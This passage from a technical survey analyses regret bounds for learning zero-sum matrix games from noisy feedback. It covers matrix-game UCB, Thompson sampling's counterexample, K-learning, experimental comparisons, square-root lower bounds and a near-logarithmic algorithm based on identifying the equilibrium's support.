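As a worst-case guarantee, this bound is weaker than Exp3's. With ten rows, ten columns and a million rounds, it is about 115,000 even with the constant 2, while Exp3's is 12,620. The difference comes mainly from a factor of √m that Exp3's bound lacks. The factor appears here because matrix-game UCB estimates every entry separately. A learner who sees the column can always ignore it and run Exp3, so the extra √m comes from this algorithm or its analysis and does not show that the problem is harder.

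O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge the difference but report that Exp3 does much worse in their experiments, which they attribute to its slowness in eliminating actions that play little part in any plausible equilibrium. They also argue that the two algorithms learn different things. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Exp3 learns to play rock every time, while matrix-game UCB learns the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the opponent then switches to paper, Exp3 loses heavily until it adapts, while the UCB learner is safe.

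The safe strategy gives up gains against the original opponent, where rock earns 0.4 a round and the equilibrium earns nothing. Over a long game against a weak opponent who never changes, Exp3 does much better, even measured by Nash regret. The claim about robustness is strongest where a run of bad rounds matters more than the total, as it might in a clinical trial.

### The failure of Thompson sampling

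Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is the main rival to UCB in ordinary bandit problems. The learner keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible games given what it has observed. In each round it draws one game at random from the posterior and plays as if that game were the true one. For a matrix game, this means playing the equilibrium strategy of the sampled matrix. One might expect it to match UCB here as well, but O'Donoghue and colleagues found a game with two rows and two columns in which its regret grows in proportion to T:

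| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | r | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

The learner knows every entry except r, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose r is +1 and the opponent knows it. Row 1 is then better for the learner against either column, and column 2 is better for the opponent against either row, so the equilibrium is row 1 against column 2, and the value is 0. If r were −1, both players would play each of their two actions with probability 1/2, and the value would be −1/2.

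The opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, column 2, in every round, so the learner never sees the entry r and its posterior stays at one half for each possibility. In half the rounds it samples r = +1 and plays row 1, and in the rest it samples r = −1 and plays (1/2, 1/2). It therefore plays row 2 with probability 1/4 and loses 1 each time it does. The expected loss stays at 1/4 per round, which adds up to 250,000 after a million rounds.

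This result requires an opponent who knows r. If the opponent plays column 2 whatever r is, the learner earns −1/4 a round in both games. That is 1/4 below the value when r = +1 and 1/4 above it when r = −1, so the learner's regret averaged over the two games is zero. An informed opponent plays column 2 only when r = +1. When r = −1 it mixes equally and holds the learner to exactly the value, so nothing offsets the loss in the other game, and the average regret is T/8. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026) bounds the average regret of posterior sampling in games with several steps, against an opponent who may use any learning algorithm.

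Deterministic optimism handles the same game without loss. The learner sets the unknown entry to its upper limit, +1, so it plays row 1 in every round. If r is −1, the opponent can exploit this only by playing column 1, which reveals r. An optimistic learner can therefore lose much only in rounds that are likely to give it information. Thompson sampling has the same property in the single-player case, but here it loses while learning nothing. The proof step that fails for Thompson sampling is V ≤ Ṽ_t. Half of the sampled matrices have a value of −1/2, below the true value of 0, and in those rounds the learner gives up reward to protect itself against a column the opponent never plays.

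O'Donoghue and colleagues concluded that determinism was crucial. Later work suggests that the crucial property is reliable overestimation, which a random algorithm can also provide. Lin (2025), in *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, adds a random bonus to each entry, with a mean of order √(log T/N) and a standard deviation of 1/N, and proves a worst-case regret bound of the same order as UCB's. With three actions per player, T = 1,000,000 rounds and N = 10,000 observations of an entry, the mean bonus in his theorem is about 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.0001, so the algorithm is close to UCB with a small amount of noise.

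Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games*, found a similar failure when they used Thompson sampling to estimate the rewards of all the learner's rows and fed the estimates to a standard full-information algorithm. Their game pays 1 on the diagonal and 1 − Δ elsewhere. Against a best-responding opponent, the learner has a fixed positive probability of playing row 2 against column 1 in every round, losing Δ each time. They fix this by building an optimistic estimate from several posterior samples. O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, described a set of optimistic strategies that guarantee low average regret. Thompson sampling always belongs to this set in ordinary bandit problems but can fall outside it in matrix games.

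None of this rules out Thompson sampling in self-play, a case that O'Donoghue and colleagues left open. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, settled a version of it in which a single learner chooses both players' strategies from one sampled matrix. They measured the duality gap, which is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response. Summed over T rounds, the gap is of order √T in any fixed game with a unique equilibrium, and of order log T if that equilibrium is pure. They also found the exact constant in front of √T, which is about 8.3 for rock-paper-scissors with standard normal noise. The opponent in this setting knows nothing that the learner doesn't, so it cannot hold back an entry it knows to be important.

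### K-learning

K-learning, the second optimistic algorithm of O'Donoghue and colleagues, keeps a posterior as Thompson sampling does, but does not sample from it. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) introduced K-learning for problems with a single decision-maker. It scores actions as a risk-seeking agent would, so uncertainty about an action's payoff raises that action's score.

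For a matrix game, let a_i be row i of the unknown matrix, and define K_i(y) as the logarithm of the posterior average of exp(a_i·y). The learner finds the column strategy y and the positive number τ that minimise

τ·ln( sum over i of exp(K_i(y/τ)) ),

and plays row i with probability proportional to exp(K_i(y/τ)). With a normal posterior, the score τ·K_i(y/τ) is the expected reward of row i against y, plus the sum over columns of y_j² times the variance of entry (i, j), divided by 2τ. The second part acts as a bonus that shrinks as the learner observes the entry. The number τ controls how evenly the learner spreads its play over rows with similar scores.

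In the game with the unknown entry r, the minimum lies at column 2 with τ approaching zero. The weight of row 2 relative to row 1 is then exp(−1/τ), which goes to zero, so K-learning always plays row 1 and has no regret.

The regret bound is

2√(nmT·ln n·(1 + ln T)).

With ten rows, ten columns and a million rounds, this bound is about 117,000, close to UCB's figure with the constant 2. However, UCB's guarantee holds for every matrix, whereas K-learning's is an average over matrices drawn from the prior, the learner's initial distribution over matrices. Regret on a matrix that is very unlikely under the prior could be much higher without violating K-learning's bound.

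### Experiments

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested each algorithm against itself and against an opponent who knows A and the learner's current mixed strategy and plays a best response in every round. They measured the sum of the absolute differences between the game's value and the expected reward in each round, which equals the Nash regret when the opponent plays a best response.

In rock-paper-scissors with standard normal noise, over 1,000 rounds and 100 repetitions, K-learning and UCB had low regret in self-play and moved quickly towards the equilibrium. Thompson sampling also did well. Two copies of Exp3 circled the equilibrium without converging. Against the best-responding opponent, Thompson sampling's regret rose sharply, as expected from the counterexample, while Exp3 slowly approached the equilibrium. When the algorithms played one another, K-learning and UCB both beat Exp3, and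 UCB slightly outperformed K-learning.

The 2020 version also includes ten-by-ten games with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. K-learning was the best algorithm both in self-play and against the best-responding opponent. UCB did relatively poorly in self-play but lost little to the best-responding opponent, against which Thompson sampling was again the worst.

The last experiment is a robust bandit problem with ten actions for the learner and five possible outcomes. Nature draws the outcomes from a distribution that changes at random every 50 rounds. The comparison includes "naive" versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, which treat the problem as an ordinary bandit and ignore the outcome. The table shows the average reward and the share of rounds with a negative reward, first against nature and then against a best-responding opponent.

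| Algorithm | Nature: negative rounds | Nature: average reward | Best response: negative rounds | Best response: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-learning | 0.7% | 0.935 | 5.1% | 0.421 |
| UCB | 3.4% | 0.995 | 18.8% | 0.299 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.3% | 0.787 | 37.4% | 0.027 |
| Exp3 | 9.0% | 1.092 | 19.5% | 0.180 |
| Naive UCB | 14.1% | 1.269 | 100% | −1.710 |
| Naive Thompson sampling | 15.9% | 1.159 | 100% | −1.703 |

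Against nature, the naive algorithms earned the most on average, and Exp3 earned more than any of the three algorithms that use the matrix, though those three had fewer bad rounds. Against the best-responding opponent, the matrix algorithms other than Thompson sampling earned more than Exp3, with K-learning earning more than twice as much. The naive algorithms lost in every round.

These results show how the algorithms behave early on in small games, but they can't show how regret grows with T. For a ten-by-ten game, UCB's regret bound exceeds T until about 9,400 rounds, even with the constant 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the length of these experiments. The Bayesian algorithms also began with a reasonable prior, which Exp3 and UCB lacked. O'Donoghue and colleagues called the computational work "far from definitive". Lin's experiments, with 50 repetitions of up to 3,000 rounds,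 agree with theirs in rock-paper-scissors. UCB and Lin's own algorithm both approached the equilibrium faster than Exp3 and a later variant of it.

O'Donoghue and colleagues end the paper by asking whether √T regret is necessary. It is in the worst case, even for games with a single column. For a fixed matrix, they conjectured that no algorithm has logarithmic regret against all opponents, though one might in self-play. Maiti and colleagues later proved that one algorithm, matrix-game UCB, cannot beat √T even on diag(2/3, 1/3). Zhang's log-squared bound leaves the conjecture open only if "logarithmic" means O(log T).

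## 2023: why standard algorithms stay at the square-root rate

O'Donoghue and colleagues had asked whether regret of order √T is necessary. In *Logarithmic Regret for Matrix Games against an Adversary with Noisy Bandit Feedback*, Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) proved that two algorithms then in use, Exp3 and matrix-game UCB, cannot avoid it, even on matrices with large gaps. Their May 2025 revision, titled *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, extended the result to Hedge and its relatives. Their lower bounds on Nash regret all use two-by-two games with constant gaps, where a learner needs few observations to find out which rows to play.

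### The cost of an inexact mixture

A learner in a game with a mixed equilibrium keeps incurring regret from small errors in its probabilities, whereas a gambler who has identified the best slot machine can keep playing it without further regret.

The formula 2/9 + d·e for the example game diag(2/3, 1/3) extends to every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed. If the learner's probability of row 1 is d above its equilibrium value, and the opponent's probability of column 1 is e above its own, the average reward is

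V + D·d·e, where D = A11 − A12 − A21 + A22.

A best response puts all its probability on one column, so e has constant size and the loss is proportional to d.

Suppose that every reward in the example game is 0 or 1, and that the learner sees the whole noisy matrix each round and plays the equilibrium of the average of the matrices it has seen. After t rounds, its probability of playing row 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.35/√t. Against the best response, the learner loses d/3 if this probability is too high by d and 2d/3 if it is too low by d, so its average loss in round t is about 0.14/√t. The total loss over T rounds is about 0.28√T, or 280 after a million rounds and 2,800 after a hundred million. More exploration would not help, since the learner already sees every entry in every round.

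### Learners that use only their own rows' rewards

Maiti and colleagues call an algorithm "myopic" if, like Hedge, it uses only its own rows' rewards and ignores both the identity of the column and the structure of the matrix. The term also covers follow-the-regularised-leader and online mirror descent, two general families of algorithms that include Hedge as a special case. Their example is this matrix:

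| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

The value is 1/2. The learner's equilibrium strategy is (2/3, 1/3), and the opponent's is (1/2, 1/2).

If the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, both rows earn 1/2 on average. Since Hedge also starts with equal weights, on average it plays each row half the time. Its probability of playing row 1 is 1/6 below the equilibrium probability, but this doesn't reduce its expected payoff as long as the opponent stays at equilibrium.

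Now suppose the opponent plays column 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/(100√T) in every round. Row 1 then earns 1/2 + 1/(200√T) per round on average, and row 2 earns 1/2 − 1/(100√T). A learner that still plays each row half the time averages 1/2 − 1/(400√T) per round, so over T rounds its expected total is √T/400 below T times the value of the game.

The learner cannot reliably detect the change. Over a million rounds, it raises the expected number of times the opponent plays column 1 from 500,000 to 500,010, while the standard deviation of this count is 500.

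The formal proof covers a narrower class than the theorem names. It assumes an algorithm that plays each row T/2 times on average when both rows pay 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Such an algorithm must still play each row at least 0.38T times on average after the opponent's shift, because almost any sequence of rewards is nearly as likely after the shift as before it. Its regret is therefore at least

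0.38T/(100√T) − 0.62T/(200√T) = 0.0007√T.

The appendix prints a constant ten times larger, which does not follow from its own figures.

Hedge satisfies the assumption because swapping the two rows leaves the distribution of rewards in this game unchanged. The proof also treats the rewards of the two rows as independent. That works for Exp3, which observes only one reward per round, but Hedge observes both, and they are correlated because they come from the same column. The conclusion still holds because the shift affects the distribution of the columns so little that Hedge's average share of row 1 changes by at most 0.01, and its regret is at least 0.0023√T.

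Maiti and colleagues only sketch an argument for other myopic algorithms. An algorithm may favour one row when the two are tied, for example by playing row 1 in two thirds of the rounds. It would do well on the matrix above, but one can choose another matrix whose equilibrium is far from its preferred mixture.

In this result the matrix is the same for every T, and the opponent plays one fixed strategy throughout each game. Only the size of the opponent's shift depends on T. This rules out a regret bound for Hedge of the form C(A) times a power of log T, because for every T some opponent raises the regret to a constant times √T on the same matrix. The constant is very small, so the growth shows only in very long games. The quantity √T/400 is only 2.5 after a million rounds and does not exceed (log T)² until T is above ten billion. The theorem concerns the growth rate and does not show that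 Hedge does badly in games of ordinary length.

Hedge received the information it needed. In this matrix, row 2 gives reward 0 against column 1 and reward 1 against column 2, so a learner that knew the matrix could infer the column from the rewards. Hedge fails because its update rule responds only to which row has the higher total reward. At equilibrium the rows have the same expected reward, and the right mixture depends on how their rewards differ from column to column.

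### Learners that do not see the opponent's column

Maiti and colleagues next consider a learner that sees the whole noisy matrix after every round but not the opponent's column, as in their example of the two rival ride-hailing firms. The proof uses the two nearly identical matrices P and Q below, where s = 1/(256√T). Both are built from a matrix with 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere.

| | P, column 1 | P, column 2 | Q, column 1 | Q, column 2 |
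|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 − s | 1/4 + s | 1/2 + s | 1/4 − s |
| Row 2 | 1/4 − s | 1/2 + s | 1/4 + s | 1/2 − s |

Both games have value 3/8. The equilibrium probability of row 1 is 1/2 + 4s in P and 1/2 − 4s in Q. If the learner plays row 1 with probability 1/2 or less, then in P it earns at most 3/8 − s against column 1. If it plays row 1 with probability 1/2 or more, then in Q it earns at most 3/8 − s against column 2. Every strategy therefore earns at least s less than the value per round in one of the two games when the opponent plays a best response.

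The learner can't distinguish the two games. After a million rounds, its average for each entry has a standard error of about 0.0005, while the corresponding entries of P and Q differ by 0.000008. Maiti and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the probability of any event differs by at most 1/4 between the two games.

Consider the event that the learner spends fewer than half of its rounds on strategies that lose at least s in P.

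- If this event has probability below 3/4 in P, then with probability at least 1/4 the learner loses s in at least half the rounds of P. Its regret there is at least Ts/8.
- Otherwise the event has probability at least 1/2 in Q. Whenever it happens, the learner spends at least half the rounds on strategies that lose s in Q, so its regret there is at least Ts/4.

Either way, the regret in one of the games is at least Ts/8 = √T/2048. This bound is only about half a point after a million rounds, because the proof uses a conservative value of s. The estimate of 0.28√T for diag(2/3, 1/3) better reflects the actual regret of a learner that plays the equilibrium of its average matrix.

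The argument works because the noisy matrices do not depend on the opponent's play. Against a best-responding opponent, a learner that observed the opponent's columns would repeatedly see column 1 in P and could conclude that it was playing row 1 too rarely. A learner that does not observe them repeats this mistake for as long as its estimates stay slightly wrong.

The matrices P and Q move closer together as T grows, while their gaps stay close to 1/4. The theorem therefore excludes any polylogarithmic bound whose constant depends only on such gaps. It could not hold for a single fixed matrix, because an algorithm that always plays that matrix's equilibrium has no regret on it. But one fixed matrix is enough to force √T regret on the learner that plays the equilibrium of its average matrix, as the calculation for diag(2/3, 1/3) shows. For a learner that sees only its own reward, Ito and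 colleagues later proved a √T lower bound using a finite set of games that does not change with T.

The theorem also assumes that the learner chooses its strategy using only the noisy matrices, not its own reward. In the model, the reward is an entry of the same noisy matrix, so a learner that compared the two could often identify the column. In P and Q, the two entries in the learner's row differ in about half of the rounds, and in those rounds the reward reveals the column. The paper's conclusion that the learner must observe the opponent's action holds if the firm sees how the market turned out but can't match its own result to one particular outcome.

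The opponent in this proof knows which of the two games it is playing and responds to the learner's current mixed strategy. Maiti and colleagues argue that this assumption is natural if the opponent knows the learner's algorithm but not its random draws.

### Matrix-game UCB

Matrix-game UCB observes the columns and uses the structure of the matrix, so neither argument applies to it. Given its lead over Exp3 in the 2021 experiments, Maiti and colleagues were surprised to find that it also has regret of order √T or more. Their example is the noiseless matrix diag(2/3, 1/3). Each entry's average is exact once that entry has been observed, so all of UCB's errors come from its bonuses, which it calculates as though the rewards were noisy.

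The opponent plays in two phases. In the burn-in phase, which lasts about half of the game, it stays close to its equilibrium strategy (1/3, 2/3) so that UCB samples all four entries many times. In the best-response phase, it always plays the column that is worse for the learner.

Take T = 10^6. After 500,000 rounds at equilibrium, the top left entry has come up about 56,000 times, the bottom right 222,000 times and the other two 111,000 times each. Their bonuses are 0.033, 0.016 and 0.023. UCB's probability of playing row 1 is then

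(1/3 + 0.016 − 0.023)/(1 + 0.016 − 0.023 − 0.023 + 0.033) ≈ 0.326

instead of 1/3. The bonuses do not cancel because equilibrium play visits the entries unequally, and the less often an entry comes up, the more UCB inflates it.

UCB now plays row 1 too rarely, so the opponent switches to column 1. Each round then adds an observation in that column, which slightly reduces one of the column's two bonuses and moves UCB back towards the equilibrium. The next table shows this recovery, with each count growing at its average rate.

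| Rounds since the switch | UCB's probability of row 1 | Expected loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3256 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 0.3289 | 0.0030 |
| 100,000 | 0.3311 | 0.0015 |
| 150,000 | 0.3328 | 0.0003 |

The recovery takes about 166,000 rounds, during which the learner loses about 350 in total. In a game of a hundred million rounds, the same calculation gives a total loss of about 4,000.

In general, UCB's error at the switch is of order √(log T/T), and each round corrects it by about √(log T/T³), or about T^(−3/2) ignoring the logarithm. UCB therefore needs a constant fraction of all T rounds to recover and loses about √(log T/T) in each, for a total of order √(T log T). A learner that corrected the error by 1/T per round would recover in about √(T log T) rounds and lose only about log T in total.

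Hedge changes its strategy by about 1/√T per round, and against an opponent at equilibrium the strategy drifts at random. After T rounds the drift reaches a constant size, so Hedge can be far from the equilibrium when the opponent shifts slightly. The algorithms that Maiti and colleagues propose move more slowly, by about 1/T per round.

The opponent in the formal proof is slightly more complicated. During the burn-in phase, it plays (1/3, 2/3) only while UCB's probability of row 1 is between 0.33 and 0.34. Outside that range it plays the best response, and UCB loses a constant amount per round. If UCB is outside the range for more than about √(T log T) rounds, these losses are enough to give the lower bound. Otherwise, the four counts are close to their equilibrium proportions when the phase ends, and UCB incurs the regret in the best-response phase that follows. The proof uses only T/1000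 rounds of that second phase, so the constant in the bound is small.

Together with the upper bound from 2021, this lower bound shows that UCB's worst-case regret grows as √(T log T), ignoring constants and the size of the matrix. The matrix is the same for every T, but the opponent's switching time and UCB's bonuses depend on T. The lower bound does not apply to other algorithms with the same feedback, such as Zhang's.

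### External regret when the matrix is known

These results all concern Nash regret, which a better algorithm or better feedback can reduce. For external regret, however, Maiti and colleagues prove that in any two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, every algorithm has regret of order √T against some opponent, even if the learner knows the matrix exactly. Ito and colleagues cite this theorem to explain why they measure regret against a different benchmark.

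Random play by the opponent is enough to cause square-root regret against the best row in hindsight, as in the earlier game with ten rows and 1,024 columns. If the opponent in the example game plays column 1 with probability 1/3, both rows earn 2/9 per round on average, so every learner has an expected total of 2T/9 and zero expected Nash regret. But the number of times column 1 comes up varies, so the row that turns out better earns on average about 0.19√T more than 2T/9, or about 190 more after a million rounds.

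This version depends on choosing the best row after the columns are known, but the theorem does not need that. The opponent commits to playing column 1 with probability either 1/3 + e or 1/3 − e throughout, where e is about 0.07/√T. Row 1 does slightly better than the value of the game in the first case, and row 2 does in the second. A learner that plays row 1 with probability 1/3 or less falls short of the better row by at least 2e/3 per round in the first case, and one that plays it with probability 1/3 or more falls short by at least e/3 in the second. The learner cannot reliably tell which case it is in from the columns it sees in T rounds, so the argument used for P and Q gives an external regret of at least 0.003√T in one of them.

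The matrix is again fixed, and only e changes with T. The √T bound depends on the opponent being able to play unpredictably, so it does not apply to the self-play setting that Tsuchiya studies.

### Nash regret or external regret

Maiti and colleagues argue for Nash regret with a rock-paper-scissors example that also assumes a known matrix. The opponent plays rock with probability 1/3, paper with probability 2/3, and never scissors. On average, paper and scissors each earn the learner 1/3 per round, and rock loses 2/3. The opponent then shifts its probability of rock up or down by 1/(16√T), which makes either paper or scissors slightly better, but the learner can't tell which.

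If the learner's external regret never exceeds T/10, then its external regret against one of the two versions of this opponent is at least √T/128, and it wins at least T/3 − T/10 = 7T/30 from that opponent. Over a million rounds, these bounds are about 8 points of regret and more than 233,000 points of winnings.

The 75-to-25 market split in the analogy is only an illustration. If a payoff of u corresponds to a market share of (1 + u)/2, the learner in this game gets between 62% and 67% of the market.

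The example shows that external regret can grow while the learner is winning by a wide margin. An opponent can also cause external regret without giving up anything. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the learner's external regret is of order √T by chance alone. The learner again loses nothing compared with the value of the game, which is a different argument for using Nash regret.

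Maiti and colleagues also object that the best fixed strategy in hindsight depends on how the learner played. External regret uses as its benchmark that strategy's total against the columns the opponent actually chose. An opponent who adapts would have chosen differently against a different learner, so that total may never have been available.

The argument for minimizing external regret is that it lets a player exploit weak opponents. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, describe the choice between equilibrium play and low external regret in terms of risk in symmetric games, where the value is 0. A player who sticks to the equilibrium never loses on average, but never wins either if the equilibrium uses every action. A player with low external regret may lose on the order of √T, but can win in proportion to T against an opponent who makes mistakes.

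A learner who already knows a safe strategy can have both guarantees. Earlier researchers had shown this when the learner sees the rewards of all its rows. Müller and colleagues proved it for a learner that sees only its own reward, as long as the safe strategy plays every row with probability at least some δ > 0. The learner's expected total reward is then at most 1 below the safe strategy's, and its external regret is of order √T/δ, apart from logarithmic factors.

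Their algorithm mixes the safe strategy with a version of Exp3 and proceeds in phases.

1. In phase k, it gives Exp3 the weight 2^(k−1)/R, where R is of order √T/δ, and gives the safe strategy the rest.
2. It estimates how much better the best fixed strategy would have done than the safe one during the phase.
3. When this estimate exceeds 2R, it starts a new phase with double the weight on Exp3.

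In phase k, the algorithm can lose at most 2^(k−1) relative to the safe strategy. It leaves the phase only when the safe strategy has done badly, and by then it has gained at least 2^(k−1) relative to that strategy. The gains from completed phases, 1 + 2 + 4 and so on, cover all but 1 of the possible loss in the current phase. In a million rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with δ = 1/3, R is about 4,400 and there are at most 14 phases.

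The safe strategy has to play every row so that the learner can explore without extra loss. Müller and colleagues cite Tor Lattimore's 2015 result that the two guarantees are incompatible under bandit feedback when the safe strategy is a single row. They also show that external regret must grow at least like √(T/δ) when the loss to the safe strategy stays bounded. If the equilibrium leaves out some rows, the learner can stay safe by running the algorithm on the remaining ones, but it gives up any gain that only the missing rows could have produced.

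An equilibrium strategy earns at least V against every opponent, so a learner who uses one as its safe strategy has Nash regret of at most 1. A learner who knows a fully mixed equilibrium can therefore achieve both constant Nash regret and external regret of order √T. Maiti and colleagues leave open whether a learner who starts without the matrix can combine polylogarithmic Nash regret with external regret of order √T.

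## 2023 to 2025: near-logarithmic regret from the whole matrix

A learner who sees the opponent's column and a noisy copy of the whole matrix after every round can beat the square-root rate in any fixed game. Maiti and colleagues proved this with an algorithm whose Nash regret grows like (log T)². The learner first plays the equilibrium of the average of the matrices it has seen, which adds little regret if this burn-in phase is short enough. During this phase it works out which rows and columns the true equilibrium uses. It then freezes its estimate for long stretches and makes small corrections to its strategy according to the columns the opponent plays.

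### Finding the support

Suppose the example game diag(2/3, 1/3) gains a third row that pays 1/9 against both columns. The value is still 2/9, and the equilibrium strategy is (1/3, 2/3, 0). Against an opponent at equilibrium, a learner who keeps playing the third row one time in a hundred earns on average 0.0011 less than the value each round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The learner therefore has to identify such rows and drop them.

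How hard this is depends on a gap that Maiti and colleagues write as Δ_g. It is the smaller of two quantities:

- the amount by which V exceeds what the best unused row earns against y*;
- the amount by which x* earns more than V against the opponent's best unused column.

In the three-row game Δ_g is 2/9 − 1/9 = 1/9. H. F. Bohnenblust, Samuel Karlin and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1950 that if the equilibrium is unique, both quantities are positive and the two players' supports have the same size, k. So the learner is looking for a k by k submatrix without knowing k.

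*Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three authors, listed the unknown k as one of two obstacles to finding equilibria in general games from noisy data. The other was the lack of a closed formula for the equilibrium of an arbitrary matrix. The regret algorithm gets around both by guessing and checking. After each round the learner solves its average matrix, takes the rows and columns that this solution uses as a candidate, and applies three tests:

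1. The candidate has as many rows as columns.
2. The candidate's equilibrium formula is reliable. When the equilibrium of a k by k game uses every action, Cramer's rule gives each probability as a ratio of two determinants. The learner checks that the remaining errors in the matrix could change these determinants by only a small fraction.
3. Every row outside the candidate earns clearly less than the candidate's value against the candidate's column strategy, and every column outside it clearly gives the learner more than that value against the candidate's row strategy.

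A candidate that passes is the game's unique equilibrium. Let (x_B, y_B) be the candidate and (x, y) any equilibrium of the whole game. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so (x, y_B) is also an equilibrium. Every outside row earns less than the value against y_B, so x cannot use any of them. Likewise, y cannot use any outside column. So (x, y) is an equilibrium of the submatrix, whose only equilibrium is (x_B, y_B).

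The opponent cannot delay these tests. With probability at least 1 − 8/T, every entry of the average matrix is within

ε_t = √(2 ln(nmT²)/t)

of its true value after every round t, whichever columns the opponent has played. The candidate passes once ε_t falls below a threshold that depends only on the matrix, and this takes a number of rounds proportional to log T. In the three-row game, the constants in the published test require ε_t to be below about 1/378. That takes 11.0 million rounds if T is a hundred million, and 13.7 million if T is ten billion. A game a hundred times as long needs a burn-in only about 24% longer.

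Playing the equilibrium of the average matrix for that long is affordable. Against any column, this strategy earns at least V − 2ε_t. One ε_t is there because the true payoffs may be lower than the estimated ones, and the other because the value of the average matrix may be lower than V. Adding this up over a burn-in of t' rounds gives a regret of at most

4√(2t'·ln(nmT²)) + 1.

If t' is proportional to log T, so is this bound. The actual loss is much smaller. The estimate of 0.28√t for the two-by-two game gives a loss of about 930 over 11 million rounds.

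### A small box around the estimate

Once the learner knows the support, it still has small errors in its probabilities. Maiti and colleagues let the opponent's own choices correct them.

The learner now keeps only the k rows of the support. It keeps all m columns, because the opponent may still play any of them. Suppose t rounds have passed, and let T1 = 1/ε_t², so that every entry is accurate to within 1/√T1. One phase of the algorithm then runs as follows:

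1. Freeze the average matrix, Â, and compute its equilibrium strategy x'.
2. Allow the probability of each of the first k − 1 rows to vary within r = 1/(D1·√T1) of its value in x'. Row k takes up whatever probability remains.
3. Start each of these k − 1 probabilities at the bottom of its range.
4. After each round, look at the column j that the opponent played, and add η·(Â_ij − Â_kj) to the probability of row i, where η = 1/(D1·T1). If this overshoots the range, move back to the nearest end.
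5. Stop after T2 = t rounds, so that the total number of rounds has doubled. Update the average matrix and start a new phase.

D1 measures how strongly errors in the entries affect the equilibrium. It is small enough to guarantee that x* lies inside the box. The burn-in also has to last until the box contains only valid probabilities.

Step 4 raises the probability of rows that would have done better than row k against the column just seen. The learner needs to know which column was played in each round, information that neither Hedge nor the equilibrium of the average matrix uses. It does not use its own reward, and it saves the noisy matrices it sees during the phase for the next estimate.

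### One phase in the example game

In diag(2/3, 1/3), the learner has one probability to adjust, that of row 1. When the opponent plays column 1, row 1 earns 2/3 more than row 2, so the probability rises by 2η/3. When the opponent plays column 2, row 1 earns 1/3 less, so the probability falls by η/3.

Take T equal to a hundred million and T1 = 10,000, and consider the phase that starts after about 764,500 rounds, when every entry is accurate to within 0.01. The general formula for D1 gives 1/20 for this game, but a direct calculation for two-by-two games allows 1/2, which makes r = 0.02 and η = 0.0002. Suppose the estimate gives row 1 probability 0.34 instead of 1/3. The box then runs from 0.32 to 0.36, and the learner starts at 0.32. The next table shows play against a best-responding opponent, ignoring the small errors in the steps.

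| Round of the phase | Probability of row 1 | Opponent's column | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32000 | 1 | 0.0089 |
| 2 | 0.32013 | 1 | 0.0088 |
| 51 | 0.32667 | 1 | 0.0044 |
| 101 | 0.33333 | 1 | 0 |
| 102 | 0.33347 | 2 | 0.00004 |
| 103 | 0.33340 | 2 | 0.00002 |
| 104 | 0.33333 | 1 | 0 |

At 0.32 the learner plays row 1 too rarely, and the opponent can exploit this only by playing column 1, which pushes the learner back towards 1/3 each time. After 100 rounds the error is gone, and the learner has lost about 0.44 in total. From then on the strategy cycles through three nearly identical values and loses about 0.00002 a round, or 17 over the rest of the phase.

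An opponent who instead plays column 2 at the start leaves the learner at 0.32, where the learner earns 0.0044 a round more than the value. If the opponent does this for the whole phase, the learner's extra earnings add up to about 3,400. The opponent can therefore either leave the learner's error alone and lose payoff, or exploit the error and thereby correct it.

If the learner had kept its estimate of 0.34 throughout, it would have lost about 1,700 to an opponent playing column 2. An error that large is unlikely after 764,500 rounds. A learner that re-solves its average matrix every round would lose about 100 over the same stretch, by the estimate of 0.28√t. Each later phase is twice as long as the one before, and this learner would lose about 140 in the next phase and about 200 in the one after. The learner with the box still loses about 17 in each phase, because its step halves whenever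 the number of rounds doubles.

The box also limits what the learner can win from a weak opponent. If the opponent plays column 2 in every round, the learner cannot lower its probability of playing row 1 below 0.32, so it earns about 0.227 per round, only slightly more than the value of the game.

### Why a phase costs so little

The bound on a phase starts from the fact that x* earns at least V against every column. Write j_t for the column played in round t, and A(x, j) for the average reward of strategy x against column j. Then

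V − A(x_t, j_t) ≤ A(x*, j_t) − A(x_t, j_t).

The right-hand side compares the learner with a single fixed strategy that is known to lie inside the box. We can write A as the frozen estimate Â plus the error A − Â. The estimate contributes a sum that the gradient steps control, and the error contributes a product of two small numbers.

For the first part, take one row i below k. Let g_t = Â(i, j_t) − Â(k, j_t), let δ_t be the learner's distance from x' in that row's probability, and let θ be the corresponding distance for x*. The row's contribution in round t is g_t·(θ − δ_t). Because θ lies within the allowed range, moving an overshooting probability back to the end of the range can only bring it closer to θ. Therefore

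(δ_{t+1} − θ)² ≤ (δ_t + η·g_t − θ)² = (δ_t − θ)² − 2η·g_t·(θ − δ_t) + η²·g_t².

Rearranging this and adding up all the rounds makes the intermediate squares cancel, which leaves

sum of g_t·(θ − δ_t) ≤ (δ_1 − θ)²/(2η) + (η/2)·(sum of g_t²).

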